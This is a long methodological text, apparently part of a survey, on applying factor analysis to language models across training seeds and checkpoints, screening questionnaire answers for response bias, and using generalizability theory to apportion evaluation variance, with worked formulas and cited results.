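*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy but often got different questions right. Their agreement on individual answers, corrected for chance, was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Factor analysis will find a factor in such differences only if a seed that helps with one question also tends to help with others.

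Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether image classifiers' errors on different images are independent. He trained 60,000 small networks that differed only in seed and compared their errors on the same test images. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Only five pairs in the test set departed from independence by more than 2%.

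As with answers drawn in fresh contexts, the items have almost no covariance. Accuracy still varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The ratio of the squared standard deviations gives a reliability of about 0.05. A network that did well on half the test images did no better than average on the other half.

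He also found conditions under which seeds differ in lasting ways:

- Short training: after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.86.
- Unstable fine-tuning: for the large version of BERT it is again about 0.86, against 0.07 for the base version.
- Unfamiliar test material: on sketches of objects, the estimated lasting differences in accuracy were more than seven times as large as on ordinary photographs.

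Large language models may resemble the short runs more than the long ones, since pretraining often goes through most of its text only once or a few times. Nobody seems to have repeated Jordan's test on them with nearly as many seeds.

### Has anyone found factors across seeds?

There seems to be no published factor analysis of abilities across pretraining seeds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. They pretrained BERT-large from five seeds, fine-tuned each copy 20 times on McCoy's sentence task, and gave the 100 resulting models a dozen stress tests with spelling errors, irrelevant phrases or misleading word overlap. Accuracy on the standard test stayed within one point.

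Most of the stress tests correlated weakly with each other. Two versions of the same test correlated at 0.8, and the tests with negation and with word overlap correlated at 0.4 to 0.5. McCoy's test for shallow strategies correlated with the others at between −0.1 and 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that the models differ along many dimensions. They got a similar result with 50 retrainings of an image classifier, where the confidence interval for every correlation between tests with corrupted images included zero. So far, there is little evidence of a general factor among models from one recipe.

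In another task, 20 fine-tunings of one BERT rated how similar two sentences were. The leading principal component accounted for 22% of the variation between models. If the models' deviations had been unrelated noise, each of the 19 possible components would have accounted for a little over 5%. Models at one extreme of the leading component treated "a man" and "a nurse" as contradictory, while models at the other did not. Twenty models are too few to trust the details, but the result suggests that seeds can vary a model's stereotypes in a systematic way.

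The 100 models in the main experiment are also not independent respondents, because each group of 20 shares one pretrained copy. For differences that arise in pretraining, the sample size is therefore five. The study's variance ratios imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance on McCoy's test and 48% on one of the negation tests.

Other suites have more pretraining seeds, though still not many. The table includes two that van der Wal and colleagues describe: the Mistral project's GPT-2 models and a set of 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. It also includes the models that Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

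| Suite | Recipes | Seeds per recipe | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT, base size | 25 | 28, for five of the runs |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Five sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 | 154 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | One | 10 | 21, not public |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Three architectures, 130 to 169 million parameters | 6 | 73 |
| Mistral project | Two sizes of GPT-2 | 5 | 600 |

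None of these samples is large enough for factor analysis. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.3 across seeds, the 95% confidence interval will typically run from about −0.11 to 0.62 with 25 seeds, and from about −0.41 to 0.78 with 10. Pooling the 50 PolyPythias runs doesn't solve this, because the first factor would then mostly reflect model size. All of these models also performed at chance on four of the eight benchmarks, so those scores would contain only noise.

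A few bad runs can also distort the correlations between tasks in a small suite. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter models had spikes in their training error and performed unusually badly afterwards. If two runs out of ten score lower on every task by four times the ordinary noise, the tasks will correlate at about 0.72 even when they are unrelated among the other eight runs.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) comes closer to a usable number of rows, with three GPT-2 models trained on each of 96 artificial languages and each model tested on 34 points of grammar. The study compared languages rather than seeds, but subtracting each language's average from its three models' scores would leave 192 independent deviations, about as many as 193 seeds of a single recipe would provide. That analysis would assume that chance in training makes the same abilities rise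 and fall together in every language.

### Why checkpoints correlate

Checkpoints provide many more rows, but nearly every ability improves with training, and two abilities that improve over the same period will correlate even if they share no mechanism.

Suppose a model's accuracy on each of two unrelated tasks rises in a straight line from 30% to 60% over 150 checkpoints, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rise adds about 30²/12 = 75 to the variance of each score and the same amount to their covariance. The noise adds 25 to each variance, so the correlation is 75/100 = 0.75. Ten such tasks would all correlate with one another at 0.75, and a single factor, the amount of training, would fit them almost perfectly with loadings of 0.87.

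Van der Wal and colleagues' data show a strong common trend among models that cannot have influenced one another. They tracked three measures of how well models represented linguistic information during training. Between models of different sizes, which share no weights, the trajectories of these measures correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 on average. Part of this correlation comes from combining seven tasks of differing difficulty in each trajectory.

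Michaelov and colleagues correlated models' word predictions with several simple predictors at each checkpoint. The correlation with one predictor, a measure of how similar a word is to its context, followed the same path over training as the correlation with word frequency. They suggest that the similarity measure may largely reflect frequency, since the two correlate at 0.67 to 0.69 across words. A researcher who saw only the two curves might have concluded that the model learned two skills together.

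### How many checkpoints count

Neighbouring checkpoints are also not independent. The weights at step 81,000 are the weights at step 80,000 plus a thousand small updates, so a model that is unusually good at a task at one checkpoint will probably still be at the next. The lag-one autocorrelation measures this dependence as the correlation between a series and itself shifted by one checkpoint.

For two unrelated series, the variance of their sample correlation is approximately

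(1/n) × [1 + 2 Σ aᵏbᵏ]

where n is the number of checkpoints, a and b are the two lag-one autocorrelations, and the sum runs over every lag k from 1 upwards. This assumes that the autocorrelation decays by the same proportion at each step. Summing the series gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

If a and b are both 0.9, 150 checkpoints give an n_eff of 150 × 0.19/1.81, or about 16. An analyst who treats the checkpoints as independent will count any correlation above 0.16 as significant at the 5% level, but with 16 observations the threshold is about 0.50. Two unrelated abilities would exceed 0.16 about half the time.

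Saving more checkpoints hardly helps. If the researcher saves twice as often, the autocorrelation rises to √0.9, or about 0.95, and the resulting 300 checkpoints are still equivalent to about 16 independent ones. The calculation also leaves out the upward trend, which would inflate the correlations even if the noise were independent.

### Detrending and differencing

One remedy is detrending, in which the researcher fits a smooth curve to each ability's scores over training and analyses only the deviations from it. A poorly chosen curve can leave some of the shared trend in the deviations. If abilities improve quickly and then level off, for example, deviations from a straight line are low at both ends and high in the middle for every ability. In PolyPythias, accuracy improved most after step 1,000 and then, in all but the largest models, dropped for a while between steps 10,000 and 100,000,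 so a simple curve would fit badly.

The other remedy is differencing, which replaces each score with its change since the previous checkpoint. This turns a straight-line trend into a constant and removes most of the autocorrelation, but it can also remove the correlation the researcher is looking for. Suppose two abilities share a slowly varying cause with a variance of 25 and an autocorrelation of 0.98, and each has independent noise with a variance of 25. Their scores correlate at 0.5. After differencing, the shared part has a variance of 2 × 25 × 0.02 = 1 and the noise has a variance of 50, so the correlation falls to 0.02.

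With several seeds, the researcher can make a better correction by subtracting the average score across runs at each step from each run's score. This removes a common trend of any shape and leaves each run's departures from the average. These departures are still autocorrelated. A spike that damages every ability in one run will also still look like a general factor, so each run needs checking for spikes first.

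Studies that compare finished models face a similar problem with model size. In *CogBattery* (2026), the first component of 54 models' scores on cognitive tasks explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size from every task lowered that share to 27%, and two dimensions remained.

### Cost and permitted conclusions

Each BERT run took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips. To match the 365 people in Peereboom and colleagues' table, a researcher would need about 630,000 such hours, for a model that is small by current standards. *ReScraper* measured seed variance only at its smallest size because of the computation required. *Model Zoos* (2022), which trained large populations of small networks, found the least variation in performance where only the seed differed. Changing the training settings as well can give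 more spread from fewer runs, but the rows then sample a range of recipes, and the factors may describe the settings. Fine-tuning seeds require much less computation, although the population represents only what can happen to one pretrained model. Checkpoints require little beyond storage once a run is under way.

A factor found across seeds would describe the training recipe, in which chance events tend to raise or lower certain abilities together, perhaps because those abilities rely on the same internal mechanisms. Sellam and colleagues' design suggests how to test this. They continued training each of their 25 models on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random, then compared each model with its earlier version. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, while accuracy barely changed. A researcher could likewise train every seed on one ability and see whether the other abilities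 that load on the factor also improve.

A factor among checkpoints would describe which abilities develop at the same time during training. This approach is closest to Cattell's P-technique, but the model starts from random weights and changes throughout, so stationarity fails from the outset. One run may still be a fair guide to others from similar recipes. Michaelov and colleagues found the same sequence of phases in every model they tested, and from step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of their own models correlated at 0.93 or more across both seeds and architectures. That similarity is good for studying how language models learn, but it leaves little variation between seeds for a factor analysis. Pretraining checkpoints are also base models, so their factors need not hold for the tuned assistant.

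## Screening the answers for response bias

Rewording a prompt, assigning a persona or retraining a model can change how the model uses the answer scale, whatever the items are about. One row may lean towards "agree" and another towards "disagree". Psychologists call this a response bias, a tendency to choose answers for their form rather than the item's content. It affects many items at once and so produces the same kind of covariance as a trait, so researchers have to look for it before they run a factor analysis.

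### How a lean turns into a factor

Acquiescence is one such bias. A model may also tend toward one end of the number scale, for instance by choosing high numbers whether 5 stands for "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Or it may tend to choose a particular label, such as the letter A, or position, such as the top of the list.

Suppose ten items are all forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and the rows don't differ in the trait. Each row has its own lean, which is the same for all ten items and has a variance of 0.3 across rows. Independent noise adds a variance of 0.7 to each item. Every pair of items then correlates at 0.3, alpha is 0.81, and a one-factor model with loadings of 0.55 fits perfectly. Nothing in the ten columns distinguishes this factor from a trait, whichever bias caused the lean.

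Changing the questionnaire can reveal which bias is influencing the answers. The table shows how three changes affect the number a model returns.

| Change | Trait | Acquiescence | Preference for high numbers | Preference for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the item's meaning | Moves to the other end | Same | Same | Same |
| Swap the verbal labels, so that 1 means "strongly agree" | Moves to the other end | Moves to the other end | Same | Same |
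| List the options from 5 down to 1 | Same | Same | Same | Moves to the other end |

Only reversing the item's meaning separates the trait from all three biases. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* swapped the labels on its rating scales, which can show whether a model prefers certain numbers but can't separate acquiescence from the trait.

### A model with one trait and one bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write one row's answer to one item as

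x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the row's position on the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one, b is the row's bias, and ε is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves a forward mean of θ + b and a reverse mean of 2m − θ + b. The trait enters the two means with opposite signs, whereas the bias enters both with the same sign. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

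θ̂ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

b̂ = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

For example, a row on a 1 to 5 scale with a forward mean of 3.8 and a reverse mean of 3.4 has a trait estimate of 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 and a bias estimate of 7.2/2 − 3 = +0.6. The row is close to neutral on the trait but tends to agree with items keyed in either direction. A balanced scale would also give it a score of 3.2, the average of 3.8 and 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. A scale with eight forward and two reverse items would give 3.56, and one with only forward items would give 3.8, so the mix of forward and reverse items changes the apparent personality.

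Across rows, the covariance of the two means is

Cov(θ + b, 2m − θ + b) = −σ²(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) + σ²(b) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

The correlation between the two means, ρ, is negative if the rows differ mostly in the trait and positive if they differ mostly in bias. If trait and bias are uncorrelated and the noise is negligible, both means have variance σ²(θ) + σ²(b), and the bias share, σ²(b) divided by that sum, equals (1 + ρ)/2.

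### The result for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 tuned models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse items. The models answered each item in a fresh context with greedy decoding. The human data came from 20,993 people who took the same questionnaire. The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse means.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
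|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that give higher ratings than other models to the first kind of item tend to give higher ratings to the second kind too. Response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same rating to every item, as pure bias would produce, but even without them the correlations between the two kinds of item ranged from +0.55 to +0.74.

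These shares are ratios, so even a modest bias would make them high if the models had almost the same traits, and the size of the bias therefore matters too. Among the 46 models with published weights, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had only slightly less bias. The correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of model size was between −0.14 and −0.25 and never significant.

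The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also report that every group of models had more bias than the average person. That comparison favours people, because opposite biases cancel in an average over individuals. Ten proprietary models are also too few for firm conclusions.

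The study then added 24 instruments for attitudes to risk, including choices between lotteries, bringing the total to 29. Some had only forward items and some were fully balanced. If a proportion p of a long scale's items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between keyed items is about σ²(θ) + (1 − 2p)²σ²(b). Bias therefore raises internal consistency most on one-sided scales and cancels out when p is 0.5. The models' results closely followed this pattern. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. The models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with almost no reverse-keyed items and fell to around zero or below on balanced scales, with a minimum of −0.52. Alpha can be negative because a short balanced scale has more pairs of items keyed in opposite directions than in the same direction (25 against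 20 for ten items).

The pattern held in ten versions of the procedure, which varied the context, the option order and whether the researchers read answers or probabilities. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the pattern isn't plain acquiescence. The cause is unknown.

Removing a model's response bias doesn't leave only noise, however. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete a word is. After separating out each model's overall offset, they found that on average 16.9% of the variance came from how particular models judged particular words. Rating words is not the same as describing oneself, so this doesn't validate the personality scores, but it shows that models can differ stably in ways other than bias.

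### The same test with personas or wordings as rows

The rows in Meyer's study are models, so its bias shares describe how the 56 models differ. The formulas work for any rows, provided each row keeps the same persona, instruction and answer format across all the items. The researcher calculates a forward mean and a reverse mean for every persona or prompt variant, then correlates the two columns of means.

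The result should be interpreted differently for each kind of row. Prompt variants are not supposed to change the traits, so σ²(θ) should be near zero, and a positive correlation is the expected sign that format shifts the answers. A negative correlation would mean that some wordings change the character being described. With personas, σ²(θ) depends largely on which characters the designer chooses. Characters whose traits range from extremely low to extremely high will have a smaller bias share than characters described only by their hobbies, even if the model's bias is the same, so researchers should report σ²(b) along with the share.

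Repeated samples in fresh contexts have no covariance between items, so ρ is about zero and the formula gives a bias share of 50% from noise alone. The researcher can correct for this by subtracting the noise variance from each observed variance before computing the share. With five forward and five reverse items and a noise variance of 0.6 per item, noise adds 0.06 to the variance of both b̂ and θ̂. If the observed variances are 0.10 for b̂ and 0.16 for θ̂, the uncorrected bias share is 38% and the corrected share is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or 29%.

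*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measures both default bias and variation among personas. Its "agree bias" is the keyed mean of the forward items minus that of the reverse items, which equals twice b̂. It averaged close to zero in about a million people who answered a 50-item questionnaire online. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

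They then gave the same models a 60-item questionnaire with 100 personas. If personas differ in a trait, its forward and reverse items should load with opposite signs, but this happened only partly for GPT-4 and hardly at all for the others. For human data, psychologists often add an acquiescence factor on which all items load in the same direction, which makes the fit of this questionnaire acceptable or close to it. With the models' answers, the estimation never converged, so this correction could not be used.

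### Yes/no questions

Acquiescence should be easiest to see in yes/no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on over 37,000 question variations about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

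When the English prompt asked about one option alone, models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral prompt. Asking "Do you agree?" had a similar effect. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than that baseline, even though "no" now meant accepting the claim. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

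The conclusion about "disagree" questions depends on the baseline. Answering "no" to such a question means choosing the first option, so the count of "no" answers should be compared with how often the model chose that option under the neutral prompt. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times under the neutral prompt and said "no" 1,476 times. All five models said "no" less often than consistent answers would have required. The English counts therefore fit a tendency to reject whatever claim the prompt contains better than a tendency to say "no". Part of the shift may also come from a preference for the first option, because the neutral prompt always named the option that later became "yes" first. Under either explanation, the English results go against acquiescence, and b can be negative in a yes/no questionnaire.

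An earlier test found no consistent direction of bias. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues rewrote 176 survey questions into forms such as "Wouldn't you agree that...?" and compared the answers of nine models. Braun objects that "yes" is ambiguous after a negative question of this kind. Tjuatja and colleagues also varied four other features known to affect people's answers, and no model followed the human pattern on all five. Models tuned by RLHF reacted less than their base models to changes that sway people, but more to typing errors, which don't affect people's answers.

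### Labels and positions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, varying which answer appeared under each letter (A, B, C and so on). A model with no label or position preference would choose A as often as any other letter. Every model deviated substantially from this pattern, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer deviated most. The preference for A remained even when A was not at the top of the list.

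The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' answers became almost uniform, whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census figures. Uniform answers are not necessarily a fault, because the questions covered traits such as sex and income, which an assistant without a persona doesn't have. But they show that once a bias is removed, the answers may contain little else.

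Results for newer models are mixed. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-listed verdict gained only 2.1 percentage points, and the answer was the same in all 33 draws for 82.7% of item-model combinations. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers shifted 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its view freely and 23.3 points towards the last option in yes/no questions. A correction estimated in one answer format can therefore be wrong in another.

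A small average effect can also hide changes to individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on social bias questions with an "unknown" option, rotating the answer options through three orders. A single fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved. The 7.8% is the more relevant figure for factor analysis, which uses the individual items.

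Researchers disagree about whether an option's label or its position causes the bias. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy when a company's service returns only text. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. When probabilities are available, a technique called PriDe, described in *SCOPE* (2025), takes less computation. It estimates a model's preference for each label from 5% of the data and then separates that preference from the answers.

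How the researcher varies the order of the answer options matters for factor analysis. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale moved the average answers of a small Phi-3 model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used the flipped order for half the samples, which balances the averages. But if each row keeps one order throughout, half the rows have answers shifted relative to the other half. On a five-point scale, 0.20 is 0.8 points, so a shift in the same direction on every item would add 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16 to the covariance of each pair. With item variances of 0.6, the items would correlate at 0.27, and ten forward items would reach an alpha of 0.78 even if they shared no trait. Drawing the order separately for each item avoids this by turning the shift into noise.

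### Flattering answers

Socially desirable answering is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Unlike the biases above, it depends on the content of the item. Answers slanted to look sociable agree with "Is talkative" and disagree with "Tends to be quiet", as an extravert's would. The forward–reverse test therefore counts this bias as part of the trait, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge.

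Suppose self-flattery varies across rows, adding a shared variance of 0.1 to each trait score, and each trait also has an independent variance of 0.3. The four traits that people admire will then correlate at 0.25 with one another and at −0.25 with neuroticism. The factor analysis may find a general factor of good character, even if the keying is perfectly balanced.

Experiments by Salecha and colleagues in 2023 suggest that the bias appears when a model recognizes a personality test. Five random items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify the test over 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its scores about as much as putting five questions in the prompt. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to 20, GPT-4's scores moved by 1.15 human standard deviations with only forward-keyed items and by 0.54 with only reverse-keyed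 items. Salecha and colleagues conclude that acquiescence can't explain the whole effect.

One remedy is to change the answer format. Okada and colleagues paired statements that were about equally desirable and asked models for a graded choice between them. Across nine models, rating items produced strongly flattering answers, while the matched pairs reduced the flattery substantially and still recovered most of the personas' stated traits. But pairing halves the number of responses from the same statements, and the researcher has to balance which statement comes first. Another option is to ask indirectly. Ye and colleagues cite work in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports but showed them when the prompt described a concrete situation.

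### Misread negation

A positive correlation between forward and reverse means can also arise without response bias. Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, as in "Do not like poetry", and language models handle negation unreliably. If a model treats this item as "Like poetry", a persona high in openness will agree with it.

Suppose the model misreads a proportion q of the reverse items. Its mean on them becomes (1 − q)(2m − θ) + qθ + b, and the covariance with the forward mean is

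σ²(b) − (1 − 2q)σ²(θ)

When q is 0.5, the trait contributes nothing to the covariance, and when q is larger, the covariance is positive even if b is zero in every row. Better items would fix this, whereas subtracting a bias estimate would only remove part of the trait.

To check whether misread negation affects the answers, the researcher can repeat the test using only reverse items without negation, such as "I keep my cool". When Meyer and colleagues did so, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negation doesn't explain their result. Personas or smaller models may behave differently. Salecha's fully reversed questionnaire did use negations, which may partly explain why it reduced the effect. Reverse items can also differ in content from forward ones, since a person who is rarely sad is not necessarily cheerful. Even in people, the two kinds of item sometimes load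 on separate factors.

### A screening procedure

The checks fit into five steps:

1. Give each trait equal numbers of forward and reverse items, and write some of the reverse items without negation.
2. Have every row answer each item with the scale listed in both directions, and average the two answers. For unordered options, use every rotation. If this costs too much, draw the order separately for each item and row.
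3. Estimate θ̂ and b̂ for each row, and record invalid answers and rows that give one answer throughout.
4. Correlate the forward and reverse means across rows, correct the variances for noise, and repeat the test without the negated items.
5. Apply an exclusion rule chosen before seeing the factors, and report the results with and without the excluded rows.

On a five-point scale, a sensible starting rule is to exclude rows that give the same answer to every item and rows whose estimated bias b̂ is above 1 or below −1. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but it should depend on b̂ alone, because comparing the bias with the trait would mostly exclude characters with average traits. If one instruction produces a large bias for every persona, the researcher should drop the instruction and keep the personas. Counting exclusions by persona will show whether the rule has changed the population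 by removing one type of character.

For the remaining rows, the researcher can subtract b̂ from every raw answer before keying, or add an acquiescence factor if the estimation converges. On a balanced questionnaire, subtraction sets each row's average to the midpoint, which introduces a correlation of about −0.02 between raw items when there are 60 items. Either method corrects a bias that is constant across a row's items.

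Neither formula can correct a questionnaire with only forward items, because its answers depend only on the sum of the trait θ and the bias b. Both formulas also fail when bias pushes answers against the end of the scale. A row with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of +1 should have a forward mean of 5.5, but the scale stops at 5. Its reverse mean is 2.5, so the formulas give a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75, both too low. A row of random answers has forward and reverse means near 3 and a bias estimate near zero, so it can pass all these checks. Asking the same items again will expose it, because the second set of answers will not resemble the first.

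## Measuring the sources of variance with generalizability theory

Asking the same questions twice shows how much a score varies by chance. A researcher who also varies the wording and the items can use generalizability theory to measure how much variation each adds. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard reference for its formulas. Classical test theory puts everything except the true value into one error term, whereas generalizability theory splits the error by source.

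### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, such as the students who sit an exam. A facet is a feature of the measurement that could have been different, such as the exam questions or the people who mark them. The researcher treats the questions used as a sample from a universe of all the questions that would have served equally well. An object's universe score is its average score over that universe.

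*CASMA Research Report 1* (2021) defines two stages of the work. In a generalizability study, or G study, the researcher collects answers under several conditions of each facet and estimates the variance components, each of which is the part of the total variance that comes from one source, such as questions, markers or a combination of the two. In a decision study, or D study, the researcher uses those components to predict how precise other designs would be, including designs nobody has run.

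The generalizability coefficient is the share of observed variance that would survive if the conditions were drawn afresh:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

Here σ²(p) is the variance of the objects' universe scores. The error term σ²(δ) is the sum of the variances of the interactions between objects and facets, each divided by the number of conditions averaged over. A question that is equally hard for everyone lowers all scores by the same amount, so its difficulty doesn't enter σ²(δ). If the absolute score matters, as it does with a pass mark, the facets' own variances also go into the denominator, and the result is the index of dependability, Φ. Cronbach's alpha is the generalizability coefficient for a design whose only facet is the questionnaire items.

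In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan gives an example in which raters marked people's work on several tasks. The variance component was 0.298 for persons and 0.493 for the interaction of persons and tasks. The components involving raters were almost zero, except for the residual of 0.148. The generalizability coefficient is 0.73 with five tasks and three raters (15 ratings per person), but 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater (ten ratings per person). People differed mainly in which tasks they did well, so adding tasks improved the coefficient more than adding raters.

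### The accuracy of one model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often one model answers questions on some subject correctly. The questions come from a large pool, the researcher writes several wordings of the prompt, and the model answers every question in every wording several times. The variance of the model's average score is

Var(mean) = σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(v)/n(v) + σ²(iv)/(n(i)n(v)) + σ²(e)/(n(i)n(v)n(s))

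where n(i), n(v) and n(s) are the numbers of items, wordings and samples. The component σ²(i) comes from some items being harder than others, and σ²(v) from some wordings producing better answers overall. The interaction σ²(iv) comes from wordings that help on some items and hurt on others, and σ²(e) from random token choice.

To estimate σ²(v), the researcher starts with the variance of the wordings' averages. Suppose a G study with 100 items, five wordings and four samples per prompt finds that this variance is 0.0025. Even if no wording were better overall, the averages would differ a little because of the random draws and the interaction between items and wordings. If those account for 0.0005, the estimate of σ²(v) is 0.002, so the standard deviation across wordings is about 4.5 percentage points.

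Let the other components be 0.10 for items, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.08 for sampling. With the 0.002, they sum to 0.212, which is the variance of right-or-wrong scores for a model that is right about 70% of the time. The table shows the D study results for four ways of dividing 1,000 calls.

| Items × wordings × samples | Item term | Wording term | Interaction term | Sampling term | Standard error |
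|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 10 | 0.00100 | 0.00200 | 0.00030 | 0.00008 | 0.058 |
| 100 × 10 × 1 | 0.00100 | 0.00020 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 × 1 × 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00200 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 | 0.047 |
| 200 × 5 × 1 | 0.00050 | 0.00040 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 | 0.032 |

The sampling term depends only on the total number of calls, so it is the same in every row. Repeating an old prompt reduces it no more than adding a new item or wording would, and doesn't reduce the other terms. Repeats are still needed in the G study, because without them σ²(e) can't be separated from σ²(iv).

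The usual standard error leaves out the wording term. A researcher with one wording and ten samples per item would calculate it from the spread of the 100 item averages and get 0.037, but the standard error with the wording term included is 0.058. With 1,000 items and one sample each, the usual figure drops to 0.014, while the full standard error is still 0.047. A nominal 95% interval based on the 0.014 figure would contain the model's universe score less than half the time.

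In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found this effect in real data. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and had three other models judge each match under five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Some benchmarks report an even narrower interval, based only on reruns of the same items. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included variation from the items and from the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

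The best allocation depends on the variance components, which differ between tasks. Messing's G study of MMLU used 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean, and the terms involving wording accounted for 2.7%. The best plan was therefore to add questions until the pool ran out, then add wordings. At the larger budgets, this plan had roughly half the error of one that used a single wording throughout.

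### How much the sampling seed matters

If the items and the wording stay fixed, only the sampling seed changes a model's accuracy from run to run. The standard deviation between runs is then √(σ²(e)/n(i)). With σ²(e) = 0.08, as above, that is 5.2 percentage points on a test of 30 items, 0.9 on 1,000 items and 0.3 on 10,000.

Published figures mostly follow this pattern. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model family, gives results for three runs of each model on each benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks and 3.1 points on the least stable one. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems. Sampling alone is unlikely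 to explain a figure of 15, because 30 independent answers would give a standard deviation of only 9.1 points even if each were a coin toss. The 15 may instead be a range between runs. Their advice to average at least ten runs is sound for tests this short.

Scores on longer tasks also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks from three models. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

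*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes 0.6% to 1.2% of its variance to repeats, but this counts only shifts that affect a whole run. Chance variation in single answers goes into the residual, which is about a quarter of the variance. Rerun noise could therefore be far larger than 1%, so the low figure doesn't necessarily contradict these results.

Scores that barely change between runs are less useful for factor analysis than for ranking models. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did 50 computer-use tasks under five seeds and scored 90.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It got full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never got full credit on six others. In a table of right-or-wrong scores with seeds as rows and tasks as columns, at most two columns would vary.

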